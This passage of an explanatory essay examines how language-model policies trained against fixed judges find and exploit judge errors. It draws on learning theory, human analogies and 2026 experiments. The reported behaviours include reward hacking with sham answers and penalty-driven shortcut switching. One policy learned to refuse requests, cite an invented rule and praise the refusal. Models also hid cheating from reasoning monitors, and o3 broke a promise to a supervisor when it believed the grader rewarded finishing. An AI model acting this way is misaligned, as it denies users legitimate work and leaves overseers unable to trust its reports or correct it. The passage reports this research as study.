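The main reply is that the few bits bear directly on whether the answer is right. A worked solution contains a lot of information, but much of it concerns wording and other details that don't affect correctness, and a model that learns by copying can't separate these from what matters. Morris and colleagues explain that with rewards, features that help tend to occur in highly rewarded answers, so their effects add up over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. Their results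 fit this account. With 13 adjustable numbers, a model reached 91 percent through reinforcement learning but only 83 percent by copying worked solutions. However, the model did not write those solutions itself, and the gap might be different if it had.

Both sides can be right, since Ord is mainly concerned with broad ability. He suggested that reinforcement learning can teach narrow skills in great depth while doing little for skills outside the training tasks. He also stressed that his figures are upper limits and that some bits are worth much more than others. Learning an evaluator's boundary is a narrow task, and the rewards give direct information about that boundary.

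The limited information in the verdicts therefore does little to keep a simple rule hidden. Locating one limit to within 1 percent takes about 7 bits, so locating a hundred separate limits would take about 700, or 0.2 percent of the 320,000-bit ceiling. Even a learner that used the verdicts very inefficiently could locate them all.

A rule with many exceptions is better protected, mainly because each exception affects only the verdicts on outputs that fall under it. The total number of bits matters less. Suppose a rule has 1,000 exceptions, and each takes 20 bits to single out from a million possible kinds of output. A full list would need 20,000 bits, still far below the ceiling.

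Learning theorists measure a family of rules by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that its rules can sort in every possible way. The dimension is 1 for a limit on a single scale, and it can be 1,000 for a rule with 1,000 independent exceptions. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) shows that the number of random verdicts a learner needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to this dimension divided by the allowed error rate, ε. Ignoring constants, reaching an error rate of 1 percent takes on the order of 100 verdicts for the simple limit and 100,000 for the rule with exceptions.

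Choosing the test cases well doesn't always help. *Activized Learning* (2011) contrasts a limit with an interval, a rule that accepts only what lies between two points. Binary search can find the interval's edges quickly, but only after some test has landed inside it. Until then, every test is rejected, which gives little hint of where to look. A policy faces the same problem when an evaluator's rule has a small exception. If one output in a thousand falls under the exception, a run of 320,000 episodes would produce about 320 such outputs. But if the rate is one in ten million, even 5.3 million episodes would more likely than not produce none.

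### People who meet the same rule again and again

People also learn hidden rules from experience, partly through the market for legal advice. *Probabilistic Compliance* attributes a gradual fall in compliance to this market. Suppose a company gets a tax benefit only if it transfers "substantially all" of its assets. Lawyers might first advise that 80 percent should be enough. If the tax office doesn't object, they treat 80 percent as safe and begin to approve deals with somewhat less. Each client may need such advice only once, but the firm's lawyers know how earlier deals turned out.

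The article describes its account as somewhat speculative and based partly on its author's experience in practice. The lawyers may also have drawn the wrong conclusion from the tax office's silence. If the office never looked at the deals, the lawyers' idea of the limit has moved without any change in the real limit. A policy in training is less prone to this error because the evaluator judges each sampled output.

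Members of the public can pool their results too. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit records to help reconstruct the credit agency SCHUFA's secret scoring method. Computer scientists study such situations as *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (2015) set out the original model, in which an institution publishes its rule for sorting applicants, and the applicants then change their details if the benefit outweighs the effort or expense. A bank applicant might open several credit cards if that improves the score.

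In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues studied what happens if a bank hides its rule and applicants learn from other people's outcomes. They used 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper and simulated the applicants with a standard learning algorithm. The bank set a demanding rule because it expected gaming. Hiding that rule made the bank's decisions less accurate, by about 9 percentage points when each applicant saw only a few outcomes and about 4 points when each saw 4,096.

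This result counts against secrecy as a policy, but it doesn't show that applicants had fully learned the rule. The extra errors came from creditworthy people who misjudged the higher threshold and fell short of it. When applicants saw few outcomes, the bank turned down about half of the creditworthy people who would have qualified had they known the rule. With 1,024 outcomes, most applicants changed their details in the right direction, but many still fell short. Applicants with few social connections did worse because they had fewer outcomes to learn from.

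In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) reached a similar conclusion about rules that change over time. In their model, applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, as students might use past admission cutoffs. In the worst case, the institution makes several times more mistakes than it would if it revealed the current rule. But these applicants see whole past rules, which is much more than a policy learns from a verdict.

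The best evidence about real people suggests the opposite. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) studied speed cameras in a town near Prague, where the police ticketed only cars going at least 14 km/h over the limit and kept that threshold secret. The cameras recorded 26 million rides by more than 1.3 million cars, including rides that did not lead to a ticket. A driver who cared only about speed and fines would have tried to find the threshold and stay just below it.

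After a ticket, the share of rides above the speed limit fell by a third, and the chance of another ticket fell by 70 percent. Many drivers slowed to just below the posted limit, but no cluster formed below the secret threshold for ticketing. The effect lasted for at least two years. Drivers had learned that the police enforced the limit, but not the speed at which enforcement began. Dušek and Traxler concluded that keeping the threshold secret probably made the tickets more effective.

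Too little information only partly explains this. A driver who got a ticket at 66 km/h but had often passed the camera at 58 without a ticket could have guessed the threshold fairly well. But testing the guess would have risked another fine to save a few seconds, and the posted limit was an obvious alternative. In Dan-Cohen's terms, the drivers fell back on the conduct rule because the decision rule was hidden. Repeat offenders, by contrast, slowed down only modestly after the first ticket and adjusted again after the second.

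The same counting limits therefore apply to people and trained policies, and what verdicts can teach them differs only in amount. A law firm with many clients is closer to a policy's position than a driver with one ticket is, but a single training run can supply hundreds of thousands of verdicts, far more than any driver could collect. Drivers also respond differently, since they can take a general lesson from one penalty and stop exploring, whereas a policy gradient has no separate step for deciding to leave the boundary alone.

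## Which parts of a fixed judge's boundary do trained models find?

A training run can supply hundreds of thousands of verdicts, but only on outputs the policy produced. The parts of the boundary that the policy finds therefore depend on the outputs it tends to produce as well as on the judge. This is the main limit on the argument that training exposes a hidden rule.

Several experiments from 2026 show how the two combine. In each, researchers trained policies against a fixed judge and checked the results against another standard that wasn't part of the reward. They mainly looked for *false positives*, outputs that the judge accepts even though they fail the standard it should be applying.

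### Which flaw comes first

Lyu and colleagues built one broken judge to check their setup, but they mostly studied the natural mistakes of seven ordinary language models. Each model judged whether the policy's answer to a math problem matched the correct answer. Language models sometimes accept an answer that contains no math at all, such as a punctuation mark, a bare claim to be correct, or an opening phrase with no solution after it. The researchers took 14 such patterns from earlier studies and measured how often each judge accepted each one on 471 problems. One judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 percent of the problems. The largest judge, with 35 billion parameters, rejected almost all of the patterns but accepted one of them 85 percent of the time.

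To predict which patterns a policy will exploit, Lyu and colleagues proposed an *exposure score*, which multiplies how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. A pattern the judge accepts often can therefore score low if the policy rarely produces it. Their policy wrote 256 answers per training step, so multiplying the score by 256 gives the expected number of rewarded examples per step at the start of training. The table shows two patterns from one run.

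| Pattern | Share of policy's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure score | Rewarded examples per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 0.013 | 3.3 |
| Sham explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 0.005 | 1.4 |

The judge was much more likely to accept a sham explanation than a claim of authority, but the policy produced claims of authority more than three times as often. It began exploiting these claims first, at step 60.

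On its own, the policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the policy to imitate 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with flawed patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that each pattern was planted at every level. They recorded all the exposure scores before reinforcement learning began.

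Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four core judges on both hard and easy problems, 9 used three further judges on hard problems, and 3 were controls with nothing planted. Lyu and colleagues counted only wrong answers that the judge accepted. They considered a pattern exploited once it had gained at least 5 percentage points among the policy's test answers at two checks in a row.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs, and each time the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure score. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. By the time exploitation began, the judge had rewarded between 234 and 804 examples of the pattern.

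A policy needs a few hundred rewarded examples of a pattern to start exploiting it, so it exploits patterns with higher exposure scores sooner. The researchers' fitted curve puts the start of exploitation at about step 138 for a pattern that initially earns 2 rewards per step, and at about step 67 for one that earns 4.

The three controls used the most vulnerable judge and hard problems, and none led to exploitation within 300 steps, but longer training might. The curve was fitted to patterns that earned roughly 2 or more rewards per step, and it may not hold for much rarer ones. If it did, and if the 19 natural examples all belonged to one pattern that the judge always accepted, exploitation would begin after about 11,000 steps, or 2.9 million answers, a little over half as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced in training.

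In the main runs, planted patterns made up about a quarter of the examples that the policy imitated. Because that share is large, Lyu and colleagues did six more runs with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose each pair so that the exposure score pointed to one pattern and a simpler measure pointed to the other. In four runs, the policy produced one pattern more often but the judge accepted the other more often. In the remaining two, the policy produced the favored pattern slightly less often, but the judge accepted it three times as often. The exposure score correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs.

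A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to this risk. One of the core judges was a general model, and another was a version of it that other researchers had trained to check math answers. The specialized judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 98 percent compared with 93 percent for the general judge. But it accepted a lone punctuation mark on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the general judge. On hard problems, the policy exploited the specialized judge in all three runs and the general judge in only one.

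### Hard problems, takeovers and patches

Policies exploited flaws only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, no pattern became common, even one expected to earn 9.4 rewards per step.

The likely reason is that GRPO compares each answer with the policy's other answers to the same problem. Early in training on hard problems, the more gullible judges accepted only about 20 percent of all answers, so a pattern they accepted half the time did better than average and training made it more common. On easy problems, they accepted about 64 percent, so the same pattern did worse than an honest attempt. Accepted answers are also rarer on hard problems, which gave an accepted flaw about 2.6 times as much advantage there as on easy ones. But the two sets of problems came partly from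 different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

This comparison within groups also explains why one flaw can later displace another. Early on, a flawed pattern is compared mainly with honest attempts, most of which fail. Once it fills most of each group, it is compared mainly with copies of itself, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain. Lyu and colleagues saw a second flaw spread in six runs, and in each case the judge was more likely to accept it than the first. Some of these later flaws had started with low exposure scores. In another run, however, the policy had stopped producing the pattern that the judge accepted more often, and the first flaw was not displaced.

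A developer who knows about a flaw can block it with a rule. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one pattern blocked in each. In two runs, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same flaw as before. In the other two, they blocked the flaw the policy had exploited first, and the policy turned to a different one after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

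The exposure scores of the remaining patterns predicted the first flaw in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern had little advantage over an ordinary answer, because the judge accepted it 30 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for all answers. A refined score that subtracts this average rate separated exploited from unexploited patterns somewhat better in the main runs, but it also failed to predict the first flaw in the fourth patched run.

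These results come from one small policy, 300 training steps and 14 patterns that the researchers already knew about. They are good evidence about which of several available flaws a policy will exploit first, but much weaker evidence about how often policies find flaws on their own.

### Mistakes that need no planting

A policy that often gets problems wrong already produces many wrong solutions that a careless judge might accept. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on grade-school math problems, using eight judges in 12 policy–judge pairs. The judges saw each problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "yes" over "no" when asked if the solution was right.

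The table gives results for the smaller policy, which had 0.5 billion parameters. The first two columns of figures compare the start of training with step 150, using 200 problems from outside the training set. The last column compares the start with steps 101 to 150, using the policy's answers to training problems.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Policy's accuracy | Judge accepts, all answers | Judge accepts, wrong answers |
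|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo-2 (1) | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| OLMo-2 (7) | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy on the 200 problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairs, averaged over repeated runs, and it collapsed under several judges. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a faulty setup or an arithmetic error. In one, every step was correct until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

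Poor training might also explain flat accuracy, so Wang repeated the procedure with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points, so its flat accuracy under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with correct rewards, so its failure to improve under the judges is little evidence that their rewards were the cause. However, the judges accepted its wrong answers more often as training continued, which shows that it learned to fool them.

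The exposure score helps explain why Wang did not need to plant anything. Early in training with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, about 76 percent of the smaller policy's sampled answers were wrong, and the judge initially accepted 27 percent of wrong answers. Treating plausible wrong answers as a single pattern gives an exposure score of about 0.2, compared with 0.013 to 0.018 for the patterns that came first in Lyu and colleagues' two-pattern runs.

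Larger judges did better than smaller ones from the same family. Of the wrong answers that the judge would have rejected at the start, the smaller policy eventually got about 98 percent past the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 82 percent past the 3-billion one and 37 percent past the 7-billion one. Size was a less reliable guide across families. The figure was 67 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 85 percent for the 7-billion OLMo-2 judge. The judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was a better predictor than size.

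Wang also tested whether a policy learns to fool a judge more slowly when the judge has a larger lead over it in capability. Both comparisons that Wang chose in advance went against this theory. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than the 7-billion one had over the larger policy. Yet the smaller policy needed about 26 steps to get half of the initially rejected kinds of wrong answer past its judge, while the larger policy needed about 90. With only 12 pairs, Wang could not fully separate the effect of the judge's own ability from that of its lead over the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it came from a different model family, so the study provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the models they grade.

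### Judges that reason before they score

Researchers knew the general pattern before they commonly used language models as judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies on reward models that stood in for a "gold" reward model. As training went on, the policies' scores from the stand-in kept rising, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. Gold scores fell less when the stand-in was larger.

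Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same design to test whether a judge is harder to fool if it reasons in writing before scoring. Their gold-standard judge was a 120-billion-parameter language model. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores for answers to general requests, such as writing an essay. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and produced their own before scoring. The researchers then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

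With judges that scored immediately, the outcome resembled the one in 2022. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's scores fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Neither a penalty for moving away from the reference policy nor detailed grading instructions written by the gold judge prevented it.

Policies trained against reasoning judges seemed to do much better. The gold judge's scores for them rose slowly at first, then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But in all 100 examples that the researchers checked, the policy with the best results used the same learned trick. It refused the request, cited an invented rule against it, added text that made the answer appear to be over, and then praised the refusal.

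The gold judge kept giving these answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where a different language model compares answers in pairs. On creative writing, it beat the benchmark's reference model about 90 percent of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5, then one of Google's leading models.

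The policy had never received a verdict from either the gold judge or the benchmark's judge, but it had found a mistake that its own judge shared with them. Training on the gold judge's reasoning may have passed this weakness on to the smaller judge. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written reasoning, policies fooled only the judges that had trained them, which is consistent with this explanation. If the researchers had looked only at the gold scores, they would have missed the exploitation and concluded that reasoning judges solved the problem.

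The starting policy also mattered. Policies built from two other models and trained against the same kind of judge did worse on the public benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attributed to differences between the starting models.

### When a penalty moves the problem

Developers often respond to a known weakness by adding a penalty. Reward models, for example, tend to favor long answers, so a developer might subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on a 3-billion-parameter policy. They set the reward to

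R(y) − λ × (number of tokens in y) / 100,

where R(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained the policy four times at each of three strengths, including zero. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
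| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Reinforcement learning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. A plausible explanation is that expressions of doubt make answers longer and reward models tend to score confident-sounding answers higher, so leaving out doubts both reduced the penalty and raised the reward model's score.

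Lamparth and colleagues use the term *bias substitution* to mean that correcting one bias in a reward model directs the policy toward another. An ordinary multiple-choice test would not have revealed the substitution they found, since the policy's scores on it did not change.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test of the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can rule the problem out, because the best policy depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. They constructed four reference policies for which the same correction produced different outcomes: one policy improved without picking up a new bias, another improved but picked up a new bias, a third picked up a new bias without improving, and the last simply got worse. All measurements on the fixed set of answers were the same in the four cases, even with access to the true rewards. Developers can tell the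 outcomes apart only by examining what the trained policy produces and measuring qualities other than the one they tried to correct. In a survey of 30 published corrections, the researchers found none that reported enough of this evidence to rule out substitution.

Penalizing a behavior can also teach a policy to hide it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehavior. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers used one language model to monitor another's reasoning during training, and penalized the second model when its reasoning showed signs of cheating. According to Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*, the penalized model learned to hide its intentions and continued to misbehave.

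The exposure score suggests that this happened because the penalty depended on what the model wrote about its cheating. Cheating that it didn't mention was much more likely to escape the penalty. If the model already cheated sometimes without mentioning it, training had examples to reinforce.

Developers can also train on a model's reasoning by accident, as Anthropic has done more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of several models' written reasoning (the "CoT", or chain of thought) to the reward function. It could have had the same effect, but exposure alone doesn't show that the models learned to hide anything.

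Google says it avoids "training directly against" its reasoning monitors, according to its safety report as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Thezvi thinks practices like Google's have not so far put enough pressure on models to make their reasoning much less useful for monitoring, though indirect pressure may be one of several reasons monitoring is getting harder.

### Finding errors is different from mapping a boundary

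In all of these experiments, policies found errors that their judges made. None shows a policy learning the whole boundary between what a judge accepts and what it rejects, and some results suggest that policies don't learn all of it.

In Lyu and colleagues' 33 runs with planted patterns, each policy could in principle have exploited any of 14 patterns, for a total of 462 combinations of run and pattern. Policies exploited the pattern in 14 of these combinations. In many of the others, the judge rarely accepted the pattern, so there was little to exploit. But on hard problems, 9 patterns earned rewards often enough to spread, yet a pattern with a higher exposure score spread instead, so the policies left these real holes in the judge's boundary largely unused.

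Training can also narrow the range of answers that a policy tests against the judge. Someone mapping the boundary would spread their tests along it, whereas a policy that finds one flaw that raises its score exploits that flaw more and more often. Other kinds of answer become rare, so the judge scores fewer of them. For instance, the policy that learned to refuse every request had little chance of producing a good essay for its judge to score.

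The errors that policies find may also lie far from the line the developers care about. In the pressure example, the judge applies its limit perfectly, and the policy approaches that limit from the permitted side. In the math experiments, the judge was meant to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the policies got wrong answers accepted because the judge sometimes failed to recognize them as wrong. Keeping the grading standard secret offers little protection against such errors, since the developers may not know about them either. Secrecy may still protect parts of the boundary that the policy's outputs rarely reach. Those parts depend on the policy as well as the judge, so developers can't identify them by studying the judge alone.

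## Does finding the boundary make a policy press against it?

Developers usually want a policy to learn their rule, and reinforcement learning is one way to teach it. If training makes a policy sensitive to the line between accepted and rejected answers, the policy might stay well inside that line. For it to press against the line instead, outputs near the line must also earn more reward than outputs further inside.

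### The pressure example with a flat reward

When a permitted level x earned x, the policy's mean climbed until its draws began to cross the limit. Suppose instead that every permitted level earns the same reward of 1, while a level above the limit still loses 0.5. The average reward is then 1.5 times the share of draws within the limit, minus 0.5, and the expected gradient is

−1.5p(t − μ),

where p(t − μ) is again the density of the policy's noise at the limit. This is never positive, so training can only lower the mean. The table shows the gradient for a limit of 0.7 and a spread of 0.05.

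| Mean | Expected gradient | Draws over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −12.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.65 | −7.3 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.60 | −1.6 | 1 in 44 |
| 0.55 | −0.13 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.50 | −0.004 | 1 in 32,000 |

A policy that starts at the limit moves away quickly and then almost stops. By the time its mean reaches 0.50, nearly every draw earns 1, so nearly every advantage is zero and the verdicts barely change the policy. A policy that starts at 0.25 stays there and, in practice, never receives a rejection. Both policies end up away from the limit, which is what developers hoped to achieve by hiding it.

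But this result is fragile. If a permitted level earns 1 + 0.01x, the reward is still almost flat, but the mean eventually settles at about 0.51 from any starting point below that. With ordinary policy gradients and the small steps used earlier, the climb from 0.25 would take tens of thousands of updates. GRPO would be much faster, because when the evaluator accepts every answer in a group, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the factor of 0.01. The mean then climbs as fast as it would if the bonus were x itself.

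### Where the pull comes from

The most obvious source of pressure is a second reward for completing the task. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment by Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire gave models math puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers however the models got them, and the models learned to look in the file almost every time. Training taught them to break a rule they had been told about, because breaking it earned reward and brought no penalty.

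*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. It shows that selection based only on task success favors a policy that always takes the task action over every alternative. The objectives designers built into the agent make no difference, because selection acts only on what the agent does.

User approval can have the same effect. Booth notes that training on the answers most likely to get a "thumbs up" can make models too agreeable. If a separate rule forbids extreme flattery, training on both signals gives a policy an incentive to flatter as much as the rule allows.

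Sometimes the same judge both sets the boundary and pushes the policy toward it. Suppose a judge gives higher scores to more confident medical answers but rejects any it classifies as reckless. The highest-scoring answer is then the most confident one it doesn't reject.

Training can pull a policy toward a trait that the reward doesn't include. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulated policy trained with GRPO on a reward that depended only on the quality of each action. The researchers gave some actions an extra trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no available action had the trait, its frequency could not change.

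The researchers could track these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In the pressure example, the expected gradient equals the covariance between pressure level and reward, divided by σ². A policy therefore moves toward the limit whenever higher levels tend to receive more reward, whether the pressure itself causes the reward or only correlates with something that does.

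### Blocking one option and leaving its neighbor

Developers who see a policy exploiting a loophole often penalize that behavior. If a penalty rules out a system's best way to reach a goal, the system may choose the most similar option that avoids the penalty, according to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI safety. In the article's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. When its programmers penalize that, it turns to cocaine. After they penalize psychoactive drugs in general, it plans to build another machine to administer them, then to pay humans to do it.

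*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a reason to expect a policy that finds the boundary to press against it. The system attempted the banned behavior because that behavior scored well, and similar options are likely to score well for the same reasons.

A narrow ban can achieve little, as shown by the formula for the best policy under a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Suppose a model can open a forbidden answer file, read a backup copy of that file, or solve the puzzle honestly. The average rewards are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.20, respectively, and the reference policy uses each shortcut 1 percent of the time. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the best policy changes as follows when developers subtract 1 from the reward for opening the original file.

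| Option | Reference policy | Best policy before the ban | Best policy after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the answer file | 1% | 52% | under 0.01% |
| Read the backup copy | 1% | 43% | 90% |
| Solve the puzzle | 98% | 5% | 10% |

The ban almost eliminates the shortcut it covers, but honest work rises only from 5 to 10 percent because the policy mostly switches to the other shortcut. Banning both would raise honest work to nearly 100 percent. Lyu and colleagues saw the same kind of switch in practice when they blocked the flaw that a policy had exploited first.

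Arbital's argument requires that the system select for whatever criterion made the banned option attractive, and that there be too many similar options for developers to list. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the center square would leave no near-equivalent, because anyone can check all nine squares. The argument also requires that developers can't fully specify what they value. If they could, they would reward that directly and need no bans.

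There are two main objections. In a reply to the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a system that maximizes a goal with a list of exceptions looks doomed, but doubted that sensible developers would build one. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests that a system could infer the general rule from the exceptions. A cleaning robot told not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones might conclude that it shouldn't break any vases. One commenter adds that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, which would favor the broad rule. Another replies that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than the rule they have in mind.

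Recent evidence is mixed. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. But some new models seldom cheat in tests. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the startup Gray Swan gave agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 percent of the time, while models from several other companies had double-digit rates. Developers can therefore reduce the pull toward a loophole, or at least outweigh it, in many situations.

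### What can hold a policy back

A policy can have a reason to approach the line and a restraint that stops it before it gets there. The table compares three such restraints in the pressure example, using the original rising reward, a true limit of 0.7 and a fixed spread of 0.05.

| Training setup | Mean settles near | Draws above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No added restraint | 0.59 | 1.6% |
| Penalty for leaving the reference policy | 0.50 | 0.003% |
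| Penalty proportional to the excess | 0.66 | 20% |
| Training limit of 0.5 | 0.40 | under 1 in a billion |

For the reference penalty in the second row, the reference policy has its mean at 0.25 and the same spread. The KL divergence is then (μ − 0.25)²/(2σ²), and at β = 0.01 the penalty balances the pull of the reward at about 0.50. The penalty does not depend on the limit, so the policy would also stop at 0.50 if the limit were 0.9, even though it could safely earn much more. A developer who makes the penalty strong enough to preserve the reference policy's caution also gives up useful changes. If the reference policy already breaks the rule, the penalty pulls the trained policy back toward breaking it.

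A graded penalty is larger for a gross violation than for a slight one. In the table, a level x above the limit earns x minus five times the amount by which it exceeds 0.7. A policy that starts far over the limit learns nothing from a fixed loss, but with the graded penalty it earns more as it moves back down.

The drawback is that slight violations carry only a small penalty, as they did for Calfee and Craswell's railroad when it paid only for the harm beyond the legal limit. The policy commits frequent small violations because doing so allows higher rewards on its other draws. Bringing the share of violations back down to 1.6 percent would require a penalty of about 60 times the excess. A graded penalty is most suitable when the real harm also grows gradually.

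In the last row, the developers train the policy as if the limit were 0.5. The policy still learns their limit and presses against it, but that limit is now safely inside the real one. The margin reduces the reward by about 30 percent, because the policy gives up everything between its new position and the old one. In a language model, the loss could be useful answers that the policy learns to refuse to give. For complicated settings, Arbital proposes a more cautious version, in which an AI would choose only from categories of action that people have approved, instead of from everything they haven't banned.

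A margin works well here because every violating level is higher than every permitted one. It protects much less against a judge's mistakes, because a wrong answer that looks correct to the judge may score high enough to pass even a stricter threshold.

### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

The policy described so far doesn't need to know what a reward or a judge is. A language model can know this, and training might reinforce a general habit of doing whatever it believes will score well. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of an AI rewarded for picking up trash. Training could strengthen a circuit that makes the AI grab trash whenever some is near, or a motivation that favors any action the AI expects to bring high reward. Either would produce the same behavior in that task.

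*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers made what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers intend.

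The researchers first trained two copies of a model on large sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy's implied the reverse. If each copy then wrote more code in the style its grader supposedly preferred, the difference between the copies measured reward-seeking. The researchers put the preferences in training documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test. They gave users the opposite preference because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

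To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. It did worst on the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend toward following the grader was strong in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

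Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

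In the first condition, the documents also stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In one transcript the researchers selected, the late version recalled this, reasoned that its grader would only run tests on the code, and broke the promise. The Prague drivers followed the posted speed limit when they didn't know the threshold for a ticket, but this model had beliefs about both the conduct rule and the decision rule and followed the decision rule. The gap widened similarly in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

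Training that rewards cheating also seems to increase reward-seeking. A model that others had trained to exploit flaws in coding tests shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second pair of models, the average shifts were 15 and 2 points.

These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its beliefs about a grader. It is less clear how often this happens, because the o3 results all come from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a small course project, but it is evidence against the idea that such training automatically produces reward-seeking.

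The habit may also appear only in situations that look graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus on the worst training tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version when, for example, a user asked for help with a terrorist plot. It misbehaved in such cases only when Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

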